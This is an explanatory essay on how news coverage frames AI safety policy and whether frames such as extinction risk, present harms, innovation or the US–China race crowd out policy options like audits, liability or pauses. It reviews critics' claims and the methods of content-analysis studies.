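# How the News Media Frame AI Safety Policy, and Whether One Framing Crowds Out the Alternatives

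## What does it mean to say that news coverage crowds out AI policies?

Journalists and commentators who write about how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI) return to a few themes: AI might kill everyone, AI already treats people unfairly, AI will make the country rich, and China will develop advanced AI first. Communication researchers call such ways of presenting an issue "frames". Critics from several camps, who agree on little else, complain that a frame they oppose gets so much coverage that reasonable policies are never considered. This is a causal claim, and whether it is true depends a good deal on which of several things the critic means.

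### What a frame is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely used definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in order to promote a particular reading of it. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, judge the people responsible and recommend a remedy, though many texts do only some of this. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. Similarly, a report on hiring software that rejects women will probably present discrimination as the problem, a careless developer as the cause and some restriction on the software as the remedy. A report on human extinction from AI has a different problem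 and probably a different remedy, even if both reports are about the same company.

The omissions in a news story may matter as much as its contents. Entman describes the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage contained two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was also possible, but political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for it, and by conventional journalistic standards a view outside their debate was not newsworthy. Because few people heard the case for negotiation, it won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to take it up. This is a nearly complete case of crowding out, although it began with politicians rather than editors.

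The word "framing" also covers two rather different practices, which Brugman (2025) separates in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. Equivalence frames word the same fact differently. For example, a journalist can write that a chatbot refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, or that it answers two. In the best-known experiment, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

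Emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue, so they change the content as well as the wording. Entman cites survey work from the AIDS epidemic in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Some researchers want to drop emphasis frames from the field because a text with a new emphasis also gives people new information, so a later change of opinion may not be a framing effect. Others reply, as Brugman reports, that politicians and journalists choose which facts to talk about as well as how to word them. This reply seems right for AI, since the frames in dispute are emphasis frames. Still, if a reader finishes an article about extinction more worried than before, it is hard to know whether the framing or the information caused the change.

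Five emphasis frames recur in arguments about AI coverage. An invented headline gives the flavour of each:

- The extinction-risk frame presents AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of control. ("Scientists warn AI could end humanity")
- The present-harms frame presents it through harms already occurring, such as bias, job loss, surveillance and misinformation. ("Hiring software turned away qualified women, lawsuit alleges")
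- The innovation frame presents it as a source of growth, products and scientific progress. ("AI-designed drug heads for trials")
- The race frame presents it as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China. ("China closes in on America's AI lead")
- The two-camp frame reduces the debate to people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up. ("Doomers and boosters go to war over AI")

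Real headlines are messier. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) puts innovation and present harms into one line, "cure cancer, cage chatbots", above a report on bills about childhood cancer, tax fraud, deepfakes and data centres. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) does not specify a danger in its headline, but the word "panic" does supply a diagnosis, that fear has got Congress moving.

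Because frames mix like this, researchers who count them usually have to decide whether an article may fall under more than one. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, allowed it. Of 5,773 *New York Times* articles mentioning artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2019, he counted 5,170 under innovation, 3,957 under competition between countries and 3,921 under ethics, an average of more than two frames per article. His test was lenient, since a single keyword was enough, but the result is still a reason not to assume that frames compete for a fixed amount of space. Over those three years, the share of *Times* articles that touched on ethics grew, while the share that touched on innovation stayed high and fairly steady.

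### The policies at stake

Crowding out needs a victim, and critics do not all have the same one in mind. The main policy options, meaning specific measures a government could take, are these:

| Policy option | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pause | Halts training or release of the most capable models, for a set time or until conditions are met |
| Slowdown | Limits how fast AI capabilities grow, without a full halt |
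| Approval before release | Makes developers get permission before releasing an advanced model |
| Outside audits | Has independent examiners check a developer's models and safety practices |
| Transparency duties | Makes developers disclose safety plans and report incidents |
| Liability | Makes developers answer in court for harm their systems cause |
| Limits on particular uses | Restricts AI in a given setting, such as gambling or hiring |
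| Chip export controls | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries |
| International treaty | Commits several governments to common rules |
| Existing law | Adds no new rules and leaves courts and agencies to apply current ones |

Several of these policies are already law somewhere or have been introduced as bills in the US Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill that would require independent audits of large developers. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists a bill to limit how sports-betting companies use AI and another, much broader than chip controls, to prohibit exports of AI technology to China. The table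 also leaves out some newer proposals. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) listed an outright ban on artificial superintelligence and a public jobs programme for people who lose their work to AI.

Each frame is only loosely tied to particular policies. Schiff associates the innovation frame with research funding and worker training, and the ethics frame with stricter regulation, but these categories are broad. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about biased software can both want outside audits. A single bill can also combine several policies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let a federal body limit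 how fast capabilities grow. If alarm about extinction helps such a bill advance, it helps liability advance too. A critic who says that the extinction-risk frame crowds out liability has to explain why the two would compete.

Leaving AI to existing law requires no bill and rarely makes headlines, so a researcher who counts bills or headlines will tend to conclude that this policy has disappeared, even in a year when the government is following it.

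### Four claims under one name

An AI policy option is crowded out if it gets less attention or support, because a rival frame is prominent, than it would otherwise have had. "Attention or support" can refer to at least four things:

1. News space: the option appears in fewer stories, or less prominently.
2. Public support: fewer people worry about the problem it addresses, or fewer favour it.
3. Lawmakers' attention: it gets fewer hearings, speeches and bills.
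4. Adoption: the government does not enact it.

An option can do well on one of these and badly on another. Incident reporting is a dull subject for a newspaper, yet three states have enacted rules on it. Hashim and Irwin thought the proposed superintelligence ban, a much more dramatic subject, was gaining traction, but they didn't expect it or any of the other bills to pass in 2026. Evidence about how much news space an option gets therefore doesn't show whether it will be adopted. News space may not lead to public support either, because, as Entman points out, what people notice in a text depends partly on their existing beliefs.

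A good reason to expect crowding out comes from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), who modelled public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, social problems compete for attention in arenas such as the news media, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity". If a newspaper can run only so many AI stories, another story about extinction displaces one about a different AI topic. But the model also includes an opposing force, because feedback between linked arenas makes problems grow. The limit also applies to the arena as a whole, so an editor who wants more room for AI can take it from housing or sport.

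All four claims require a comparison with what would have happened had the rival frame been less prominent, and that comparison is hard to make. A decline over time is not enough. For example, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI once openly advocated licensing, or approval before release, for powerful models, but the politics then shifted and agreement began to form around published safety frameworks instead. An innovation or race frame may have crowded licensing out. But CSIS also reports that officials came to fear the costs of regulation, and they might have done so whatever the papers printed. By December 2026 licensing was back, in a Senate bill called the MONITOR Act, and several explanations could account for both its decline and its return.

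Researchers can test how news coverage affects public support for a policy by showing different articles to randomly assigned groups. They can't randomly assign coverage to Congress, so to study its effect on lawmakers' attention and on adoption, they have to compare periods, places or bills, which nearly always differ in other ways too.

### Shares and counts

Two people with the same figures can disagree about even the simplest claim, the one about news space. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories on AI in one year, 40 of them about bias. The next year, extinction becomes a big topic, and the papers run 300 AI stories, 60 of them about bias.

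| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI stories | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Stories about bias | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Bias as a share of all AI stories | 40% | 20% | Halved |

The table supports both a critic of the extinction-risk frame who says that bias's share of AI coverage has halved and a defender who says that bias has never had so much coverage. Which figure matters more depends on the audience. Someone who reads ten AI stories a month, picked more or less at random, used to see four about bias and now sees two, while a Senate aide who looks up everything on bias now finds 60 stories instead of 40.

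But neither figure measures crowding out as defined above, because the table doesn't show how many stories about bias would have run if the extinction frame had not taken off. The two years of data are consistent with the frame having reduced that number, increased it or left it unchanged. If new products would have tripled AI coverage anyway, with the old mix of topics, there would have been 120 stories about bias, and the frame reduced the number by 60. If coverage would have stayed where it was, there would have been 40, and the frame added 20. If there would have been 60 anyway, the frame had no effect.

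Journalists and some activists made a similar claim about environmental groups, that climate change had pushed biodiversity and other older causes off the agenda. Boscarino (2015), in *Paving the way or crowding out*, tested this claim on eight large American organisations. At the Environmental Defense Fund, whose spending she could trace over the longest period, climate spending rose from $6.1 million of an $18.7 million programme budget in the late 1990s to over $47 million of $101 million in 2013. Spending on everything else fell from about two-thirds of the budget to a little over half, but grew from under $13 million to almost $54 million. Boscarino had expected the groups' lists of active issues to shrink once climate became a priority, but the average number of issues rose significantly in five of the eight groups and did not change significantly in the other three.

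Her evidence counts against the simple version of the crowding-out charge, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and an issue can stay on a group's website while receiving very little work. She also found that the groups had begun to present their older issues through climate. By 2013, climate was one of the Natural Resources Defense Council's seven priority areas and featured prominently in five of the other six. Forests and oceans were still on the list, but partly as ways of talking about carbon. News stories could similarly begin to present bias or job loss through another AI issue, and counting stories would not reveal the change.

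### From coverage to law

The four claims line up as stages in a process. In the version that critics usually seem to have in mind, coverage changes what the public thinks, the public puts pressure on lawmakers, and lawmakers change policy:

**News coverage → public opinion → lawmakers' attention → policy**

There is also a shorter route. Lawmakers and their staff read the news themselves, and may act on it whether or not any voter has noticed:

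**News coverage → lawmakers' attention → policy**

Schiff's data give some reason to take the shorter route seriously. He compared weekly numbers of *Times* articles on AI with tweets about AI by members of Congress and by the public. In weeks when *Times* coverage was one standard deviation higher, Congress tweeted about AI about 13 percent more than its weekly average, while the public's tweeting barely changed. The link to Congress was only borderline significant when he modelled all three groups together with a time lag, and he cautions against reading the simpler comparisons as causal, since outside events may have affected all three at once. His "public" was also a poor stand-in for the electorate, since it consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI. Congress also appeared to influence the *Times*, which published more about AI when Congress tweeted more about it. That fits Entman's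 view that a frame in the news often shows who won the contest to put it there.

An effect has more chances to fade along a longer path. If each of the three links in the longer chain passed on half of a change, only an eighth of it would reach policy, and if any link passed on nothing, none of it would. A critic may therefore be right that one frame fills the newspapers but wrong that it has kept a good law from passing. We need to assess the evidence for each link separately, and to distinguish the direct path from newsroom to legislature from the one that passes through the public.

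## Who says which policies are being crowded out?

Commentators make at least five claims about which frame dominates AI coverage and which policies lose out as a result:

1. The distraction hypothesis: talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
2. The two-camp claim: coverage that reduces the debate to two opposing sides hides the policies in between.
3. The panic claim: alarmed coverage leads to heavy regulation and costs the public the benefits of AI.
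4. The race claim: talk of growth and of beating China leaves little room for caution or for agreements between countries.
5. The reinforcement claim: worries about AI feed one another, so little gets displaced.

### Extinction talk and present harms

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 set off the first big round of this argument. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of major AI companies and hundreds of academics and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

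A prominent reply was *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature. It argued that if people picture AI as an all-powerful machine, countries will compete to build and control it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk, while other communities get no hearing.

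A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on who benefits. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that focusing entirely on extinction takes attention away from "things that are really important right now". Blake Richards and his co-authors made a broader complaint in the magazine Noema in July 2023. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) cites their worry that extinction claims distort public understanding, research funding, corporate priorities and regulation.

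Critics differ about which policies are crowded out. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI in classrooms were growing across party lines. She thinks the executives' talk about the end of the world is convenient for them whether or not they meant it.

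In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp want governments to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights. They also want attention to election misinformation, discrimination, data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. They attribute the crowding out of such concerns to the way longtermists, who give great moral weight to people not yet born, often compare policies by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. For example, one programme might be certain to save a million people alive today, while another would cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. If a trillion people could live in the future, the second programme would save 100 million lives in expectation, 100 times as many as the first, although nobody can check the one-in-10,000 figure. Müller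 and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future risks could inform each other, but they don't see how cooperation can last if these calculations always favour work on extinction.

This objection applies to funders and officials who reason by expected value, but much less to newspaper readers, who probably don't. Its example of influence also doesn't involve the news. A fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. That is evidence of access, but it doesn't identify a policy that Heinrich would otherwise have pursued.

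Other critics blame journalists more directly. Marx (2026) titles his piece *The media has the AI threat all wrong*. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on academic ethicists who fault both the technology leaders who forecast disaster and the reporters who invite the forecasts. In contrast, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats the warnings mainly as advertising by AI insiders, who imply that a machine that could end humanity must be worth a great deal of investment. If the companies are the source of the problem, better journalism might reduce it but not eliminate it.

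The advertising theory does not easily explain Nick Clegg's position. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. So at least one large AI company had a senior executive making the distraction argument, presumably because he believed it or thought it was good for the company.

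### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the argument in opinion pieces and interviews, where its steps are easy to miss. Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, reconstruct it like this:

- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk has four effects. (a) It increases hype about AI and investment in it. (b) It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. (c) It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. (d) It leads politicians to aim legislation at possible future AI.
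- Premise 2: If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
- Conclusion: Talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Both premises are empirical. Premise 1 contains four separate causal claims. Whether Premise 2 is true depends on how attention, money and legislative time work in practice, although its "if" makes it look like a point of logic.

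For each effect in premise 1, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw action away from present harms:

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not shown. Money could support work on both kinds of risk |
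| (b) Executives dominate | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement | Doubtful. Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too | Possibly, if they push for self-regulation |
| (c) Companies talk about the future | Limited evidence. Google's chief executive publicly called biased image outputs "unacceptable" | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used staff agreements to restrict talk of risks | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms |
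| (d) Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | Doubtful. The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | Possible in principle |

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Their strongest objection, to (a), is that critics have mistaken two results of ChatGPT's success for cause and effect. Even with a common cause, the extinction talk could have had some additional effect of its own, but somebody would need to measure it.

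Parts (c) and (d) look better for the critics now than they did when the paper appeared. Its examples come mostly from 2023 and 2024. Since then, members of Congress have introduced several bills about the most advanced models, and in a single week three of the industry's best-known executives warned of catastrophe. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. The institute has an obvious interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

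Premise 2 is doubtful for a different reason. It assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that extinction is such a broad worry that it may lead people to consider many other dangers too. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone concerned about bias might spend a budget on cleaning up training data, which someone concerned about extinction might consider useless.

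Even if none of the four effects exists, Mitchell's simpler version of the argument could still be right, since it requires only that people have limited attention. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's 2023 data as evidence that interest in present harms held steady or grew. But as in the example of the invented newspapers and their 60 stories about bias, interest can grow and still be crowded out. Experiments can avoid this problem when measuring public opinion, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since run some.

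### The options between the camps

People who object to the two-camp frame disagree about who is in the camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a preprint that followed the pause letter, describes a conflict between people concerned about AI's existing social harms and people concerned about future systems that escape human control, and labels these stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment". Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, divides the debate into accelerationists, who want rapid deployment of even very capable models, and doomers, who demand extensive testing before release. A researcher who studies biased hiring software would fit the preprint's "Ethics" camp but not clearly either of Frazier's.

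The preprint lists seven questions on which people disagree, including whether uncontrollable AI might cause extinction, whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, and whether companies benefit from talk of existential risk. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers. Opinions cluster, so most of these combinations are probably rare, but two camps can represent only two of them.

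The preprint's proposed mechanism comes from research on political conflict. When people sort themselves into opposed groups, they stereotype each other more easily, and fewer people hold a mix of views that would let them vouch for one side to the other, which makes cooperation harder. The preprint cites climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as warnings, and says both traditional and social media exaggerate the conflict over AI. But it doesn't say which law would have passed in a calmer debate, so its claim about crowding out is hard to test.

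Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, describes the middle ground more specifically. He wants Congress to create a vetting process, with expiry dates and regular reviews, for models with dangerous hacking abilities, and to give government testers more money and staff. Hospitals, banks and water systems would get time to prepare, and the public would still get most AI tools quickly. He considers this a pro-AI position and calls the choice between speed and safety a false one.

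His own history of the debate raises a problem for the claim, though. Frazier says that the accelerationist–doomer divide gave way within days in the spring of 2026. British government tests had found that an unskilled attacker could use the newest models to carry out extensive cyberattacks, and the White House, until then firmly accelerationist, was reportedly considering reviews before release. If test results could put such reviews back on the agenda within days, lack of evidence may have done more than the two-camp frame to keep them off it for years.

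In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev describe three camps and argue that each narrows the choice of policies by treating AI's future as largely settled. People who fear extinction want centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms consider the damage too deeply rooted for reform to work. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto-style text from each camp. This is a good way to learn what each camp regards as possible, but it can't show that officials considered fewer options after reading the texts. They also credit work on present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act, which fits poorly with their claim that this camp's story makes governance seem pointless.

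### Alarm and light regulation

Nature's editors thought that talk of extinction would weaken the case for regulation. Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, and her co-authors, who work at think tanks that favour light regulation, blame much the same talk but think it will produce far too much regulation.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. In their account, it starts with commercial incentives. A Guardian editor reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios, and news organisations noticed. Frightening coverage then puts pressure on politicians, who respond to whichever harm looks most prominent. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think the likely result is strict rules on imaginary dangers, which could block openly released models and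 life-saving inventions. They want lawmakers to act on demonstrated harms, and they complain that scare tactics "crowd out reasoned deliberation".

Their best example is from Britain, where the investor Ian Hogarth published a Financial Times column about "God-like AI" in April 2023. He proposed that governments confine the most ambitious research to a secure facility. The column was the newspaper's most-read story that day, and in June the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce. The appointment is a case of alarm leading to influence, although the government did not adopt his proposal.

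The rest of the evidence is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues note that state AI bills rose from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 in April 2024, but these figures come from two different trackers and cover bills on any AI subject. They also concede that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals, and their examples of real intervention concern more ordinary problems, such as Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT over privacy.

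The panic they describe can't have caused the rise in public worry they single out. A Monmouth University survey found that 56 percent of Americans were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, up from 44 percent in 2015. They call a New York Times column about Microsoft's unsettling Bing chatbot a turning point in coverage, but Monmouth published the survey on 15 February 2023, one day before that column and weeks before the pause letter.

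Even their historical comparisons support different conclusions about how panic affects policy. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons helped hold back nuclear power for decades. But they also recall a massive panic about electricity, which policymakers did not act on and which faded as people saw the benefits. So a panic in the press can pass without much effect on the law.

Later writers extend the charge to other kinds of alarm. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in the newsletter of the AI education company deeplearning.ai, describes an "anti-AI coalition" that surveys the public to find which messages will turn people against the technology. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) complains that false predictions of disaster make it hard to advance important technology. The panic claim then also covers stories about lost jobs, and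 nobody who holds the distraction hypothesis would accept that those stories are part of the problem.

### Growth, China and precaution

People who make the race claim see a very different debate, one dominated by enthusiasm and national rivalry. They think these crowd out both precautions at home, such as testing and limits on use, and cooperation abroad, such as a treaty.

Ridicule is one way policies get crowded out. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 techno-optimist manifesto, dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and presents optimism as a moral duty. Anyone he persuades will see caution as irrational and won't weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

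Appeals to national interest can also crowd out alternatives. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that Americans are subsidising an unstable industry on the premise that adopting AI is a "national strategic priority". Glickman, Kak and Myers West, two of whom direct that institute, object that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries competitive. If they are right, a government that drops regulation to help its largest companies may get little in return. Scherer argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of all parties assume AI will transform the world, so even those who criticise it rarely ask what happens if it turns out to be a financial bubble.

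The Trump administration before the spring of 2026 is the clearest example of the race claim in practice. As Frazier describes it, the vice president dismissed safety concerns in a speech in Paris, the administration withdrew earlier AI policies as barriers to American dominance, and a Justice Department task force set out to challenge state AI laws. However, officials made these decisions, and they may have supplied the race frame to journalists, as politicians did in Entman's Gulf War example, rather than getting it from them.

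It is also unclear whether extinction talk helps or hurts international cooperation. Nature's editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine would drive countries to compete for it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, said on Fox News in September 2026 that the danger leaves countries no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* quotes the interview. Both reactions are possible, so we can't determine which policy frightening articles favour by counting them.

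### Fears that reinforce one another

Other writers deny that different worries about AI compete much with each other. The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editorial twice, first in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then on his own in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the second reply, he asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, since good regulation has to deal with both, and he calls the polarisation between them an unnecessary distraction.

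Most of his paper defends the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L, so the threshold falls as L grows. Price compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers put the real rate nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species.

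This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks extinction deserves no attention, but an incomplete reply to the distraction hypothesis, which is about what extinction talk does to other policies. A risk can deserve attention and still take it from something else. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and says that this calls for joint work on both kinds of risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* responds to the same scarcity by recommending that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, while making sure they understand the existential one.

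For two worries about AI to reinforce each other, addressing one has to help with the other. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This might work because, according to the preprint on binary thinking, people in both of the camps it describes want to address competitive pressure and weak accountability.

Reinforcement may be more common among individual readers than in institutions with limited time or money. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Crowding out may also happen in only one direction. Even if stories about extinction leave people just as worried about bias, stories about bias may make them less worried about extinction.

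### What each claim predicts

According to the distraction hypothesis, the dominant frame is extinction; according to the panic claim, it is alarm in general (with extinction as its most extreme form); and according to the race claim, it is growth and national rivalry. These claims can't all be right about the same coverage, but they could be right about different periods. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* looked back in March 2026 on a debate that had moved on from extinction, six months before the subject returned to the headlines. Weiss-Blatt herself, in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, saw the mood shift from threat towards opportunity. Critics who wrote in June 2023, early 2025 and September 2026 may each have described the coverage of their time fairly well.

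The claims also imply different consequences, which makes them easier to test. A rise in AI bills after a wave of extinction stories would count against the claim that such stories weaken regulation, but it would be consistent with both the panic claim and the reinforcement claim. To tell those two apart, one would have to read the bills to see whether they address demonstrated harms or only speculative ones.

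| Claim | In news coverage | In public opinion | Among lawmakers and in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction hypothesis | A surge in extinction stories leaves fewer stories about present harms than there would otherwise have been | People who read about extinction worry less about bias, jobs and privacy | Rules on present harms stall when extinction talk is loudest |
| Two-camp claim | Stories quote the extremes and seldom explain audits, liability or testing | People who read about the fight lose interest in intermediate policies | Intermediate bills stall, then advance when the two-camp frame fades |
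| Panic claim | Stories about danger outnumber stories about benefits | People who read alarming stories want stricter rules | Strict laws follow waves of alarm and go well beyond demonstrated harms |
| Race claim | Growth and China dominate, and treaties and precautions seldom appear | People who read about the race prefer speed to safety | Subsidies and deregulation advance while safety rules and treaties stall |
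| Reinforcement claim | Stories about different AI harms rise together | People who read about extinction worry about present harms as much as before, or more | Bills on present and future harms advance together |

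## What frames do studies find in AI coverage?

Each of the five claims about crowding out implies a prediction about the news. Testing these predictions requires content analysis, in which researchers use fixed rules to record what a large number of articles contain. The results depend heavily on the rules, so two teams can read much the same newspapers and publish very different percentages.

### How researchers count frames

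A content analysis starts with a choice of outlets, dates and search terms. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They searched print editions from November 2020 to November 2022 for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents, but not for "AI", because it also matched things like authors' initials. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, did search for "AI" and then had to remove stories about Air India. Only 8,924 of their 48,201 search results had artificial intelligence as a central topic.

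Search terms can also bring in unrelated articles, which is easy to overlook. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) collected articles in more than 30 languages for the European Commission and the European Parliament. They wanted stories about AI that generates text and images, but their Greek search terms included the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence. This is probably why one of the main topics they list for May 2023 is the Greek government's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

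The next step is a codebook, which defines the categories and gives examples of each. Zai and colleagues used six frames:

- Boon and bane: AI will bring a golden age, or it will overrule or destroy humanity.
- Progress: AI is useful in everyday life, or it does concrete damage, for example to privacy.
- Economic consequences: AI brings wealth, or it costs jobs or leaves the country behind its rivals.
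- Scientific and technical uncertainty: AI has flaws, and nobody fully understands it.
- Ethics and morality: some uses of AI are right and others wrong.
- Public accountability: somebody should regulate AI or take responsibility for it.

These categories don't match the five frames that the critics argue about. The codebook groups extinction with utopia, places rivalry with China under economics, and counts some present harms as "progress". It is reasonable and is based on earlier studies of how the press covers new technologies, but it suits slightly different questions.

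Zai and colleagues trained eleven people to apply the codebook by recording every frame they found in an article and who had voiced it. They dropped about 1,000 of the 2,594 articles because these mentioned AI without making any point about it. The remaining 1,588 contained over 6,800 frames, an average of more than four per article.

People disagree about what an article stresses, so researchers have several coders read the same sample and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage overstates reliability because coders who guessed would sometimes agree by luck, about a tenth of the time with ten options. A kappa coefficient corrects for this. If coders agreed on 73 percent of cases, kappa would be (0.73 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.70, the value Zai and colleagues report for frames. This is a respectable score for a concept that is hard to define, though it allows for disagreement in roughly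 a quarter of cases.

Computers can code articles much faster than people can. The crudest method is a keyword list, which assigns an article to a frame whenever a listed word appears. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and researchers then decide what each group is about. More recently, researchers have given large language models whole articles and written instructions much like those for a human coder.

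Zai and colleagues coded their articles by hand and then again with a topic model. Progress was the most common frame under both methods, at 35.5 percent of frames by hand and 29.6 percent by topic model. However, the human coders classed most uses of this frame as favourable to AI, while the topic model classed most as unfavourable. The methods disagreed in the same way about the economic consequences frame. Zai and colleagues mainly attribute the disagreement to the topic model, which doesn't take enough account of context, and they are probably right. But a critic with only one set of results could have cited these newspapers as evidence of alarmism, using the topic model, or of boosterism, using the hand coding.

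### Articles with more than one frame

Another choice that changes the totals is whether an article can count under several frames. Suppose a researcher has 100 articles about AI:

- 40 report product launches and nothing else.
- 30 report product launches but include a paragraph on bias.
- 20 are about bias.
- 10 are about an executive's warning of extinction, and also mention the company's new product and the problem of bias.

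A keyword list would put the last ten articles under all three frames, while a coder who had to choose each article's main frame would put them only under extinction risk.

| Frame | Articles that mention it | Articles in which it is the main frame |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 80 | 70 |
| Present harms | 60 | 20 |
| Extinction risk | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

Present harms appear in 60 percent of the articles by one rule and 20 percent by the other. Both figures are correct, but someone worried that bias gets too little coverage would prefer the 20 percent figure, and someone who thinks that worry is exaggerated would prefer the 60 percent figure. Dividing by the 150 mentions instead of the 100 articles would also reduce extinction's share from 10 percent to under 7.

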